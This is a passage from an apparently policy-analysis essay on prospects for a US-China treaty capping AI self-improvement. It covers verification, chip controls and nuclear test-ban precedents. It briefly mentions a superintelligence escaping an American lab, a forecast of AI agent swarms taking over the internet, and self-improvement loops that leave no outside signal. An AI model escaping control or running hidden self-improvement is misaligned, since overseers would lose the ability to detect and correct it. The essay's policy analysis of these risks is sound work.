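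The Party could deal with the danger from Chinese laboratories without a treaty. Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on a general AI law. The Party could use that law to ban uncontrollable AI, and it could keep the strongest controllable systems for the state. But its only remedy for a superintelligence that escaped from an American laboratory would be an agreement with Washington.

### Why Beijing might refuse

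Distrust is the most obvious obstacle, and it has not eased in the past few months. Free Press Journal reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the Shenzhen summit. After the September exchange over Amodei's essay, the Bulgarian news site Vesti judged that Beijing treats domestic AI safety and international competition as separate matters and is not yet inclined to accept outside limits on development.

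However, governments usually sign arms control agreements because they distrust each other. They first need a shared vocabulary. Gong Ke suggested in Hong Kong that the two countries put the incident mechanism into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report. That would be useful preparation for a ceiling, since governments that cannot agree on the definition of an accident will not agree on what counts as an unapproved self-improvement loop.

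The question of verification is harder to answer. Training a large model takes a lot of electricity and many chips in one place, which inspectors can look for. But the results in the section on Chinese companies came from agents improving software over days or weeks, and nothing outside the building would reveal that work. Altman and his colleagues' old remark about a surveillance regime applies most strongly here.

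Compliance with a ceiling could be partly verified. Xue Lan has suggested that only China and the United States can advance the largest models, which would leave fairly few places to monitor. OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity over time, although the figures are commercially sensitive. If laboratories in both countries did the same, each government could see roughly how fast the other was moving without sending inspectors into its data centres. But a laboratory could publish figures for one model and keep a better one secret. Inspectors would eventually have to visit, and neither government has offered to admit the other's.

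Chip controls may be the obstacle Chinese officials mention most. In its 1 December statement, the Commerce Ministry said the new American restrictions on remote computing were meant to suppress China's AI development. World Journal, citing figures from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that more than a fifth of China's AI computing power was abroad in 2026. Without the restrictions, the share might have risen to nearly a third. Beijing imposed its own export controls on certain advanced robots and their components at the end of November, and the trade truce between the two countries was due to expire in January.

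Washington could also relax its chip controls in exchange for Beijing accepting a ceiling. If Washington fears what China might build with advanced chips, a verified ceiling would remove part of the reason for withholding them, and Chinese companies could use the chips to serve customers. Neither government has proposed such an exchange. Amodei wants a safety agreement that leaves the controls in place, and American officials value the controls for preserving the US lead as well as for preventing disaster.

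The last obstacle is the difficulty of leaving commercial AI free while limiting self-improvement. Coding assistants are among the most valuable commercial products, and laboratories also use them to automate their own research. In an example from outside AI research, Business Standard reports that Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits in a closed loop, proposing a design, receiving a score from an automated evaluator and trying again with no human input between rounds. A pharmaceutical company could use the same kind of loop on molecules, and an AI company could use it on training software. Inspecting the product would not show which company was breaking the rule.

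The rule would have to depend on who is using AI and for what. Anthropic's 14-day wait does this on a small scale, since it restricts one purpose inside one company. A treaty could likewise cover only work on training new models at laboratories with very large computing clusters, leaving out hospitals, factories and most software companies. Disputes would remain over borderline cases, because a company could truthfully describe work like that of Z.ai's agent as routine engineering.

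### The nuclear test bans

China has been the latecomer in a negotiation over a dangerous technology before. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the monopoly of the existing nuclear powers, and called for every country to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons. It tested its first bomb fourteen months after the treaty was signed.

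China carried out 45 nuclear tests, the last on 29 July 1996. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions of any size, on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature.

The pattern resembles the difference between a freeze and a common ceiling. Beijing rejected a limit that would have stopped it before it caught up with the others, and signed one after it had finished. Its 1963 demand for complete disarmament also somewhat resembles its present preference for the United Nations. In both cases it could answer a narrow proposal by calling for a much wider one that was unlikely to happen soon.

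The history is slightly more encouraging than that. China accepted a permanent stop to nuclear testing in 1996 after carrying out only a small fraction of the more than 1,000 tests the United States had done, presumably because it judged that its weapons were good enough to deter an attack. If Beijing came to see AI in the same way, it might accept a ceiling once it was close to the American level, without insisting on matching it first.

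The comparison with nuclear test bans fails in several respects. A nuclear power can reach a point where its weapons work and more tests add little. AI has no such point yet, so Chinese leaders would find it difficult to know when they had enough. Seismic stations can detect all but very small underground explosions from thousands of kilometres away, but a self-improvement loop gives off no such signal. The test-ban diplomacy also took 33 years. Amodei has predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slow down (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Even if he is wrong by several years, negotiators would have much less time than they had for the test ban.

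During the nuclear test ban talks in the 1990s, China wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had considered using for large excavations. It dropped the demand in June 1996, partly because nobody could reliably tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. Negotiators could ban both because peaceful explosions had almost no economic value. A ceiling on AI would have to separate permitted AI from forbidden AI, and the permitted part may be worth trillions of yuan.

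China also has not fully accepted the treaty it signed in 1996. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it is not in force. Washington has questioned whether China has strictly kept to a ban on explosions of any size, and Beijing denies breaking it.

A ban on superintelligence, unlike both test bans, would apply to something no country has. In that respect it is more like the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose members promise not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. China had none there to give up, but did not join until 1983.
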